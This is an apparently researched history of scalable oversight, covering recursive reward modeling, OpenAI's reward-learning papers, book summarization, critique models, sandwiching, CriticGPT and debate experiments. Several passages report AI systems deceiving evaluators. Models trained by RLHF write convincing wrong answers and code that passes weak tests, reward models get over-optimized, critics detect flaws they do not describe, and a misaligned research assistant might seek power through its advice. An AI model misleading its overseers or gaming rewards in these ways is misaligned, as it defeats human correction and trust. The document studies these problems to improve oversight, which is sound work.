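Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined this risk in his comparison of proposals by asking what each method would produce if training worked perfectly. For amplification by imitation, the limit is an enormous tree of people consulting other people. Researchers can at least reason about such a tree, because they know something about how people behave and can choose and instruct the participants.

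The limit of recursive reward modeling is a tree in which people consult models, each of which learned from the judgments of people who consulted other models. Nobody knows exactly what reward modeling produces in the limit, and Hubinger thought some of the models might be deceptive or pursue harmful goals. He called it a very open question whether the whole tree would be aligned.

He also considered what happens when models care about the final result. Reward modeling can train an agent to plan over many steps, which makes it more useful. But if the agents in the tree have different preferences about the final output, they might "jockey for control" of it. In the novel example, an assistant that favored a certain kind of ending could describe the weaknesses of every other ending in more detail. Each report might be accurate, but the person would still end up rewarding the novels the assistant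 preferred.

To counter this, Hubinger added another training objective. The person, working with the current model, would estimate the probability that the agent or its reward model would deceive people or do something catastrophic, and training would reduce that probability. He could not tell whether the recursive scheme would make this easier or harder. Reward modeling might produce deceptive agents more often than imitation does, but it might also produce assistants better at inspecting other networks. The person making the estimate still depends on a model that may be deceptive.

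Leike suggested in 2022 that developers could handle such failures by watching for them and retraining the agent, if they had a reward function they could trust in the new situation. In a recursive scheme, that reward function comes from judgments the assistants helped to make. If the assistants are the problem, developers need other evidence to show it, such as human judgments made without the assistants' help.

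### Five tests for later work

Leike and colleagues did not run a recursive experiment, and they cautioned against treating the proposal as a plan that achieves alignment. They described their research direction as ready for experiments and suggested starting with games whose built-in score researchers could hide from the agent. They also limited the problem to one agent serving one user, leaving aside whose preferences should count when people disagree.

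Researchers have since tested whether AI assistance improves people's judgments, but that is only one part of the scheme. Five questions show how closely a later system follows the 2018 proposal, including one that uses AI graders in training:

1. **Does a learned reward model supply the reward?** A program that runs unit tests or compares answers with a key does not count, because it hasn't learned anything from judgments.
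2. **Did developers train the assistants by reward modeling too?** The proposal is recursive because one round of reward modeling produces the help for the next. A general-purpose model that someone has merely instructed to write critiques would not be enough unless reward modeling had also trained it.
3. **Does the assistants' help shape the next system's reward?** Critiques may make people better judges, but the loop closes only when the resulting judgments train another system.
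4. **Is the task beyond what people can judge unaided?** Assistance that saves a competent reader some time addresses the cost of oversight. The 2018 proposal was also meant for work that the reader could not assess at all.
5. **Does human judgment remain at the base?** People can delegate much of the evaluation, but the chain of assistants has to start from one that people judged themselves, and people have to keep judging the later agents with its help.

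## Which of the planned next steps did OpenAI and DeepMind take?

OpenAI extended reward learning from games to language models, and by 2022 it was using the method on models it offered to customers. In 2021 it built a system for summarizing whole books, in which a model trained by reward learning helped people judge the same model's work on harder tasks. This system came closest to what the 2018 papers had proposed, although a person could have judged its summaries without help by spending more than 12 hours reading. In 2022 OpenAI adopted the narrower goal of building an AI system that could do alignment research under human supervision.

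### The timetable

In 2023 Christiano recalled the schedule he had in mind after the first experiments with human comparisons:

| Step | Planned date | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning with language models | First half of 2018 | September 2019 |
| First amplification prototype with language models | Around the end of 2018 | September 2021 |

He called both estimates about 2.5 times too optimistic, which roughly matches the publication dates. Counting from the middle of 2017, the first step took 27 months instead of 12, or 2.25 times as long. The second took 51 months instead of 18, or 2.8 times as long, if the book summarizer counts as the prototype. The amplification experiments of October 2018 came out on time, but they used puzzles such as permutations, and a program took the place of the person.

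The technology caused part of the delay. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, helped Christiano build a prototype using an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for text, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He wanted to start with reward learning and then go beyond it with debate. Christiano remembers Irving as the more convinced of the two that language was the right place to start. The team that Irving set up in 2018 had to build much of its own infrastructure because OpenAI was still developing GPT-2, the language model the team would use.

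### Reward learning moves to language

The team published its first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The paper gave two reasons for working with language. People use it to express complicated goals, and an AI system needs it to tell people things that will help them supervise it. Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all depend on AI systems communicating in this second way. The researchers doubted that language models were ready for the full schemes, but described their work as "a step in the direction of scalable reward learning for language". This supports Christiano's later account of the project's purpose.

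OpenAI used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. A person saw the start of a text and four possible continuations, and picked the best. The reward model began as a copy of the language model, so it did not have to learn English from the comparisons.

The researchers also changed the reward. Let $x$ be the text the model receives and $y$ what it writes in response. Let $\rho$ be the original language model, $\pi$ the policy in training, and $r$ the reward model's score. Training maximizes

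$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}.$$

The second term penalizes the policy for writing text that the original model would have been unlikely to write. Suppose the policy is 100 times as likely as the original model to produce a certain summary. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value the team used for news articles, the penalty is $0.1 \times \log 100$, or 0.46. Without the penalty, a policy rewarded for positive-sounding text wrote strings such as "easily easily easily". The penalty also keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable.

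The model needed little feedback to learn simple matters of style. Training with 5,000 comparisons produced continuations that evaluators preferred to the original model's 88 percent of the time when the goal was positive feeling, and 86 percent of the time when it was vivid description. Comparisons collected before training worked as well as those collected throughout, unlike in the Atari experiments.

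Summarization went less well. The team collected 60,000 comparisons, but the model mostly learned to copy. It took whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. The evaluators, who worked for the data company Scale AI, still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news articles. They liked the first three sentences of the source slightly better than the model's summaries.

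Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying. Evaluators who mainly checked whether sentences came from the source could also work faster. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that what people had judged did not match the quality they wanted. They mainly blamed poor data quality. Collecting the data while training ran had made this worse, because it left them little time to catch careless work.

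A programming error during one run showed another limit of human feedback. The error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model learned to produce the text people rated lowest, while still writing fluent English. Because the instructions told people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep, so they didn't find out until training had finished. Evaluators had rated the output correctly throughout but couldn't stop the run, and the researchers suggested giving them a way to do so.

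### Better judgments of short summaries

For its next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the team took more care over the human judgments. It collected comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches. The researchers gave evaluators detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and kept checking that the evaluators' judgments matched their own. Evaluators and researchers picked the same summary 77 percent of the time, slightly more often than two researchers agreed with each other (73 percent).

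The task was again to summarize Reddit posts. Evaluators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the posters' own summaries in 61 percent of comparisons. For a model about ten times as large that had only learned to imitate such summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Some of the advantage came from the feedback models' longer summaries. After correcting for length, evaluators still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model about 65 percent of the time. That model also summarized news articles well, although it had received no feedback on news.

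Leike later called this the first convincing demonstration that reward learning works on language models and that developers can train a system toward a goal as vague as "a good summary".

Stiennon and colleagues also measured the effect of optimizing a policy too strongly for the reward model's score. They trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties for departing from the original model. As the penalty weakened, people liked the summaries more at first, then less, even as the predicted scores kept rising. Eventually, the scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. Any scheme that trains on a learned reward has this problem, including one whose reward model learns from a person assisted by AI.

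Collecting the judgments also took far more human time than in 2017, when an Atari game needed about five hours. This data set of 64,832 comparisons took thousands of hours, plus a lot of the researchers' own time. Training the larger model by reinforcement learning took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor. The researchers thought reward learning was still more promising than demonstrations for tasks that take great skill or a long time to demonstrate well.

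People could read a Reddit post and check a summary of it in a minute or two. But the researchers wrote that they were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the result. They suggested that one approach was to train AI systems to help people evaluate quickly and accurately, and they cited the 2018 paper on amplification.

### Summarizing a book in pieces

OpenAI applied this approach to summarizing novels. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes its method as directly inspired by the 2018 papers on iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling. Christiano and Leike, who led those papers, managed the project.

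The books were mostly fiction and averaged more than 100,000 words. Evaluators took over 12 hours on average to read one and more than an hour to summarize it. The team estimated that the human time behind its 100,000 or so judgments and demonstrations would have paid for summaries of at most 2,000 whole books. It therefore divided the work into levels. A program cut each book into short passages, the model summarized each passage, and then it summarized groups of those summaries until one was left. A typical book produced a tree like this, with length measured in tokens (words or pieces of words):

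| Level | What the model summarizes | Summaries per book | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 600 tokens of the book | About 200 | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | About 3 | 384 tokens |
| 3 | The summaries from level 2 | 1 | 384 tokens |

The model's input also included its summaries of earlier parts of the book at the same level, as many as would fit, to identify the characters. The same model wrote the summaries at every level.

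Training at a given level proceeded as follows:

1. The best existing model produced the summaries below that level. At level 0 there was nothing below, and the input was the book's own text.
2. Evaluators wrote some summaries of this input themselves, and the model learned to imitate them.
3. The model wrote pairs of summaries of the same input. Evaluators chose the better of each pair, judging whether it covered what mattered, was accurate and made sense on its own.
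4. A reward model learned to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning trained the summarizer on its scores.

Suppose the program has cut a chapter into ten passages. To compare two summaries of one passage, an evaluator reads the passage, which takes about two and a half minutes, and spends another minute and a half choosing. To compare two summaries of the whole chapter, the evaluator reads the model's ten short passage summaries instead of the chapter. Those summaries make this harder comparison quick, which is the assistant's role in the 2018 example of judging a novel.

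The team rewarded each summary separately, so a passage summary was not penalized for making the chapter summary worse. They trained the model on the lowest level first, because people would have wasted time judging chapter summaries built from bad passage summaries. They then added the first level-1 task in each book, and finally tasks from the whole tree of summaries. Whenever the model changed, its summaries changed too, so its input at the higher levels always differed a little from what it had trained on.

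### How good were the book summaries?

Wu and colleagues tested the system on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two evaluators read each book, each wrote a summary, and they rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, got a 6 for just over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15 percent. Human summaries sometimes got those scores too, but were far better on average.

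The model's summaries often read like lists of events and left out important things. Its best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* began with his election in 2008, while the best human summary started with his school days in Hawaii and covered his marriage and his years in the Senate.

Among the larger models, those trained with reward learning did much better than those that had only imitated human summaries. The team ran a fairer test on the lowest level, using a smaller model. Training on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons gave better summaries than training on 20,000 demonstrations, even though comparisons took about a third as long to collect. With half as much data, the two methods were about equal, so comparisons became more useful once the model was fairly good.

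The most important result for the larger plan was disappointing. Models trained only on the first level-1 task in each book and the passages beneath it summarized whole books about as well as models trained on the entire tree. The last model trained on the entire tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues did not know why, and could not rule out a bug or bad luck. One possible cause, which matters for any recursive scheme, is that poor summaries at one level made evaluators' judgments at the next level noisier. The summaries that evaluators relied on got worse higher up the tree, and evaluators agreed less with each other when their input was less coherent.

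The experiment therefore showed that a model can learn to summarize passages and combine the summaries, and repeat the process on much longer texts. It did not show that human judgments at the upper levels improved the system, as they would have to in further rounds of recursive reward modeling.

Splitting the book also lost information. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Other details, such as small signs of growing love or resentment, matter only in combination, and each is too minor for a chapter summary. Ought's evaluators had run into the same problem with short quotations from movie reviews.

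### What the book experiment left out

The summarizer meets four of the five tests for recursive reward modeling set out earlier. A learned reward model supplied the reward, reward learning had trained the model that helped people judge, the assisted judgments trained the next version, and people made the judgments at every level. It falls short on the remaining test because books, though long, are not beyond human judgment. For the same reason, people could check whether the method had worked by reading the 40 test books.

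Wu and colleagues listed several differences from the 2018 proposals. One was that a fixed program split up the books, whereas in iterated amplification a person would decide how to divide the task and a model would learn to do so. Cutting up a text is also the easiest kind of division, since every part of the job is another summary, and it offers little guidance on how to divide up the evaluation of an economic policy.

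The team also skipped distillation, in which one fast system learns to do the whole task. A distilled summarizer would read a book and write the summary directly, but the GPT-3 models of the time could take in only 2,048 tokens, far less than a book. The researchers did not expect a distilled model to save much anyway, because most of the computing went into summarizing the passages. Without distillation, no faster system replaced the slow one, so the experiment covers only part of a round of amplification.

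The remaining difference is that the team told evaluators comparing two chapter summaries to judge them only against the earlier summaries they were based on, not against the book. If the model had wrongly reported a marriage proposal in an earlier summary of *Pride and Prejudice*, a chapter summary that included the proposal would be faithful to its input, and an evaluator should prefer it to one that left the proposal out. The reward at the upper levels therefore measured agreement with the model's own earlier work, including its mistakes.

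In recursive reward modeling, the person is supposed to judge the actual task, using the assistant's work as help. Wu and colleagues would have preferred that arrangement, in which evaluators could check the original text whenever the summaries seemed confused, and perhaps ask the model questions. They chose a simpler version because the input limit was short and the preferred one would have required more engineering and been harder for evaluators. They wrote that their experiment counts as recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries are seen as help for the person judging the higher ones. That fairly describes how the work was organized, but in training nobody judged whether a summary was true to the book.

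### Reward learning becomes a product

While some of the team worked on books, others applied reward learning to the requests OpenAI's customers were making. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the resulting model, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, which a GPT-3 model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 requests. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly. This last step used about 31,000 further requests, which needed no human labels.

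The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. On tasks that required using only information from a given text, InstructGPT added information that wasn't there 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The final training runs took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT on human preferences too.

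Leike wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that he would have been amazed if human feedback had been worth even a fivefold increase in model size, let alone a hundredfold. He also pointed out that training had used only about 300,000 attempts, few enough that people could have judged them all. At a minute each, that would take 5,000 hours. Saving human time had therefore become a less pressing reason to use a reward model when judgments were quick, but an assisted overseer who needed half an hour per attempt would still take 150,000 hours.

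Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT as part of the longer plan, calling reward learning a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. They cited the 2018 papers on amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling, and gave the book summarizer as an example of using reward learning on a task that is hard to judge. They acknowledged that working on existing models meant not facing the problems that arise only with superhuman ones, but said it would quickly show them what worked and test the method with real customers.

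The contractors who trained InstructGPT had no AI assistant to help them. The researchers generally told them to skip requests they lacked the expertise to judge. This was sensible for a product, but it left out the cases that amplification was meant to handle. InstructGPT still followed some instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, even though both were rare in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues found this encouraging, because people can't supervise every task a model performs.

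Assisted evaluation would matter less if models reliably carried good behavior over to work that nobody had judged. Leike argued in his essay that developers should try hard not to depend on this, because they can't notice when the good behavior stops carrying over unless they evaluate what the system does. He thought this kind of generalization should make supervision take less effort, but not replace it.

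### The people change places

Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind between the 2019 paper on fine-tuning language models, which he co-wrote, and the 2020 paper on summaries, whose acknowledgments credit him with guidance on earlier versions. Christiano took over the team, then known as the Reflection team. By his account, the 2020 project refined reward learning until it seemed ready for use in products. Some members then began applying it to products, an effort that Ryan Lowe came to lead and that eventually became a separate team. Others attempted amplification, the planned next stage, starting with simple tasks in which people needed AI systems to solve parts of the problem.

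The papers differ slightly from Christiano's account of the split. Ouyang and colleagues credited InstructGPT to a single Alignment team led by Lowe and Leike, and the book project also came from the Alignment team. Christiano may have been describing a later separation, or one that mattered more inside OpenAI than in its publications.

Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to concentrate on theory, and Leike came from DeepMind to replace him. Leike had been lead author on DeepMind's paper on recursive reward modeling, which helps explain why the proposal had its first large test at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, lead author on OpenAI's debate paper, was by then working at DeepMind.

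DeepMind also continued to train language models on human judgments. In 2022 its researchers, including Irving, introduced Sparrow, a dialogue system trained by reward learning. When Sparrow answered a factual question, it could search the web and show raters the evidence. This gave raters some help from the system they were judging, much as Leike and colleagues had imagined an assistant looking up background information. But raters were still assessing short replies, and Sparrow was not part of a chain of assistants trained to evaluate harder and harder work.

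### A smaller goal in 2022

OpenAI published its plan in *Our approach to alignment research* in August 2022. The goal was to build an AI system aligned well enough to "help us solve all other alignment problems". OpenAI planned to train AI systems with human feedback, train them to help people evaluate, and train them to do alignment research. The first two parts came from the earlier plan. The Decoder, a technology news site, illustrated the second with the book summarizer, whose chapter summaries could help a person judge the summary of the book. OpenAI was also working on models that write critiques for human evaluators.

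In the third part, OpenAI planned to have AI systems produce most of the alignment research, including the work needed to align their successors. People would gradually move from doing the research to reviewing it with AI help. This gave the other two parts a different purpose than they had in 2018, when Leike and colleagues were looking for a method that would keep working for superhuman agents.

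Leike wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that he had imagined solving alignment once and for all, until large language models changed his mind. A few years earlier, the most likely route to advanced AI had seemed to be training agents from scratch in games and simulations, and those agents would have learned little about people. Language models had already learned a great deal about human preferences and did not start out with their own goals in the world.

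An automated researcher would also be easier to make safe than an agent running a company. Leike listed several things it could do without, including internet access, a permanent memory, contact with large numbers of people, and long-term goals. It could be worse than people at most subjects. It would not have to report every flaw it noticed in a proposal, as long as people had another way to find them.

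Leike recognized that the job was more dangerous in one way, because developers would use the research to build the next generation of AI systems. A misaligned AI doing the research could try to gain power through the advice it gave, so people would have to examine its work especially closely. The plan therefore still depended on people being able, with AI help, to tell good alignment research from bad. Leike thought that human researchers depended on this too, because someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else to adopt the solution if nobody could evaluate it.

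Another difficulty was that alignment research resembles other AI research, since both involve writing code, training models and studying the results. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes a post from March 2022, *An MVP for alignment*, in which Leike conceded that a system very similar to an automated alignment researcher might speed up AI in general more than it speeds up alignment. By the time an AI system could contribute seriously to alignment, it might already be automating other AI research.

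Leike answered later that year that people would automate AI research anyway. Once they did, he said, a company whose alignment methods were inadequate could assign more computers to the problem, which would be easier than persuading colleagues to stop work they were excited about. He expected developers to have an incentive to do this because each would want its AI to be aligned with it. But a company in a race also has an incentive to use those computers to get ahead, and it is unclear from his argument which incentive would be stronger.

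In July 2023 OpenAI created a team for this work, called Superalignment, co-led by Leike. Filan interviewed him that month about the plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. The team had a four-year deadline, but OpenAI dissolved it in 2024, after about a year, and Leike left for Anthropic, a rival AI company.

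## Does help from an AI system make human judgment good enough to train on?

AI systems have helped people find mistakes in summaries and code, and answer questions they could not reliably answer alone. In debates, they have also helped weaker models judge stronger ones, though not in every pairing. Nearly all of these experiments measured only the judgments, so they don't show whether an assisted judge stays reliable once developers train a policy to win that judge's approval.

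### What training does to unaided judges

Stiennon and colleagues found that optimizing too strongly for a reward model produced worse summaries, but people could see that they were worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reward learning could cause a more serious problem by making wrong answers more convincing.

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a language model with 7 billion parameters received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. They trained the model against two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other from ChatbotArena, a public website where users compare the output of two models.

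In the programming task, another model of about the same size wrote solutions in Python. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so a program gave a reward whenever a solution passed the two easiest unit tests. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The 10 programmers, all students, had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

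| Task and reward | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval of the models' outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more accurate. In one version of the reading task, evaluators did worse than chance. The evaluators had not become careless, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

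Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. The programming model's faulty code became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3 percent, but the evaluator could easily find its error.

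When Wen and colleagues used the correct answers as the reward instead, accuracy improved and the models' mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than the rest of the training procedure.

The programming reward was only an imitation of human checking, and the evaluators had three minutes, which is not enough to read a 5,000-token passage properly. Developers could allow more time, but for the tasks that amplification was meant to reach, no realistic amount of time would let one person check everything. A short time limit is therefore a reasonable way to study the problem early.

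Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the network's internal activity. Their method did little better than guessing, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. An assistant that inspects another network, one of the forms of help Leike and colleagues suggested in 2018, may therefore miss deception that nobody deliberately trained into that network.

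### Critiques of summaries

OpenAI had begun testing a remedy two years earlier. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write short critiques of summaries by imitating critiques people had written. Each summary covered one topic in a longer text. Evaluators had to list every flaw they could find, and some also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

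Assisted evaluators listed about 50 percent more flaws in roughly the same time. But people may accept bad suggestions, which would make the list longer without making it better. Saunders and colleagues therefore had some writers produce deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. Evaluators found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without it. The writers judged almost the same share of the criticisms valid in both groups, 71 percent with help and 73 percent without it.

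The critiques also lowered people's overall opinion of the model's own summaries. Working alone, people found fault with 54 percent of the summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. With critiques, they found fault with 78 percent and gave an average rating of 4.9.

Leike wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that this made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modeling, because helping people evaluate was easier than he expected. He suggested this might be because the evaluators were not very careful, or because models that are not very smart can still be good at noticing random flaws. If either explanation is right, the benefit might not carry over to careful experts judging difficult work. The task was also easy, taking people up to about ten minutes, and even the assisted evaluators missed more than half of the planted flaws.

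Reward models usually learn from comparisons, where the result was much weaker. Saunders and colleagues had first tested whether critiques helped one person agree with the combined judgment of five unassisted people about which summary was better. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, but the model's critiques produced only a small improvement that could have been due to chance. They then switched to having people list flaws, a task they thought would show the effect of assistance most easily. The 50 percent figure is therefore good evidence that critiques draw attention to flaws, but weak evidence that they would give a reward model better comparisons.

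### Flaws a model can detect but does not describe

An assistant can help only with problems it describes. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to write summaries, judge whether a summary contained a flaw, and describe the flaw. They wanted to know whether it could detect flaws it did not describe.

To find out, they had the model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. In one condition, they kept the summary that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, they had the model criticize both summaries and kept the one whose criticism people judged less serious. If the model's own rating picks better summaries, it must be using information that its critiques leave out.

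The rating picked better summaries than the critiques did, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. The gap was similar on a kind of logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticize. However, their ability to describe flaws did not improve relative to their ability to detect them.

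Part of the gap may have a harmless cause. The model might recognize the style of a writer whose summaries tend to be poor, without having found anything wrong with the summary itself. Leike thought the gap was surprisingly small, and his team had struggled to find a clear case of it in toy tasks and in a set of programs they had made for the purpose. But it worried him that the gap did not shrink as models grew.

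If developers skipped the critiques and used the flaw rating directly, the rating would tend to repeat whatever the human labelers systematically missed, because it is learned from their labels. A critique at least gives the person something to check.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

A study of assistance needs a task that its judges cannot do alone and a way to check their answers. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task where a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less so than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting the experts, who check the results only at the end.

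Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simple version at Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of specialized exam questions, and from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used. They had five minutes to answer each QuALITY question about a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Some of the time they could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, which was often wrong.

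| Who answered | MMLU, correct | QuALITY, correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined answers of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants and the model did better together than either did alone, so the participants were not simply copying the model's answers. They learned to trust it on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. For exam questions, they asked about each possible answer separately and restarted the conversation in between, so one reply could not influence the next. For stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up. Without being told to, they were dividing a question into parts, much as the person in iterated amplification is supposed to.

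Participants also became more confident, sometimes too confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent. Their answers were then combined in a vote that gave more weight to more confident participants. Even when the vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19 percent of the time on MMLU and 12 percent of the time on QuALITY. Developers who trusted these most confident answers as training labels would have trained on wrong answers at those rates.

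The study was small, with 100 questions per condition and ten participants. Bowman and colleagues excluded the best performer in each group of five, because those two people scored 84 and 89 percent unaided and so did not need the assistant. Excluding them fits the logic of sandwiching, but makes it harder to observe cases where assistance fails to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, feedback that people supervising a superhuman system would not have. The researchers suggested that developers could train a model on answers obtained this way, but did not try it.

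### A critic trained to find bugs

Code is a harder test, because experienced programmers often miss bugs. Researchers on OpenAI's Superalignment team built a code critic called CriticGPT from a model in the GPT-4 family. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how they trained it.

Their main difficulty was that people who do not know what is wrong with a program cannot easily tell which critique of it is best. The team therefore paid contractors to plant bugs:

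1. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug, and described the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor ran an existing critic on the altered code, to check that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts.
3. The same contractor rated several critiques of the code. Having planted the bug, the contractor could easily see which critiques mentioned it.
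4. A reward model learned these ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that scored well.

This is ordinary reward learning applied to the assistant, as recursive reward modeling requires. Saunders and colleagues had used only imitation.

The team had contractors review the same code as CriticGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than they did. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on planted bugs, and 63 percent of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. People had already spotted ChatGPT's own errors once, so CriticGPT's thoroughness gave it less of an advantage there. McAleese and colleagues noted that some people could surely outperform the model, but these contractors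 were typical of those who supplied ChatGPT's training data.

The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than the model did. They caught about as many bugs as the model alone. They commonly deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, which suggests that they helped mainly by removing false alarms. This is close to the division of labor Leike and colleagues had hoped for, where the assistant searches for problems and the person checks what it finds.

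CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training examples that people had rated "flawless", and most of those examples were not about code. So developers had been training on judgments that an assistant could have corrected. McAleese and colleagues measured how many errors a critic can find, but not how much a model improves when developers correct its training data.

### Debate before a weaker judge

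A critic rewarded for finding faults may report them in sound work, and the person has to tell which complaints are real. In a debate, the other side can answer these complaints. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, since a person hears one system's case and decides whether to accept it.

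According to the same paper, experiments have found that both human and AI judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In an early study with people, many of the errors came from consultants obscuring relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate would have a reason to bring back up.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue over several rounds for different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. Debate helped in this setting, but later work, reviewed below, found that its advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the story. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from the debaters quoting useful passages. This helps a judge with too little time, but it does not show that debate helps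 someone who has all the evidence and cannot follow the reasoning.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models as judges and added tasks such as mathematics and coding. Debate again beat consultancy. However, the researchers wrote that strong evidence for debate would require judges to do significantly better with it than when answering on their own without the article, and they did not find this. They also thought consultancy was probably easy to beat, because a consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time is bound to mislead the judge.

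When the stronger model could choose which answer to defend, a judge hearing a debate was less likely to reinforce the model's wrong answers than a judge hearing only a consultant. This setup is closer to training, where a policy proposes its own answer and the judge decides whether to reward it.

### Debate as a source of rewards

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested that decision. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. Both sides argued for their own conclusions, so the consultancy condition no longer forced a model to argue for an answer it believed was wrong.

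Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed the judges' written reasoning to see how often a correct verdict involved independent checking.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Correct verdicts with independent checking, consultancy and debate |
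|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points, not significant | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant | 67%, 53% |

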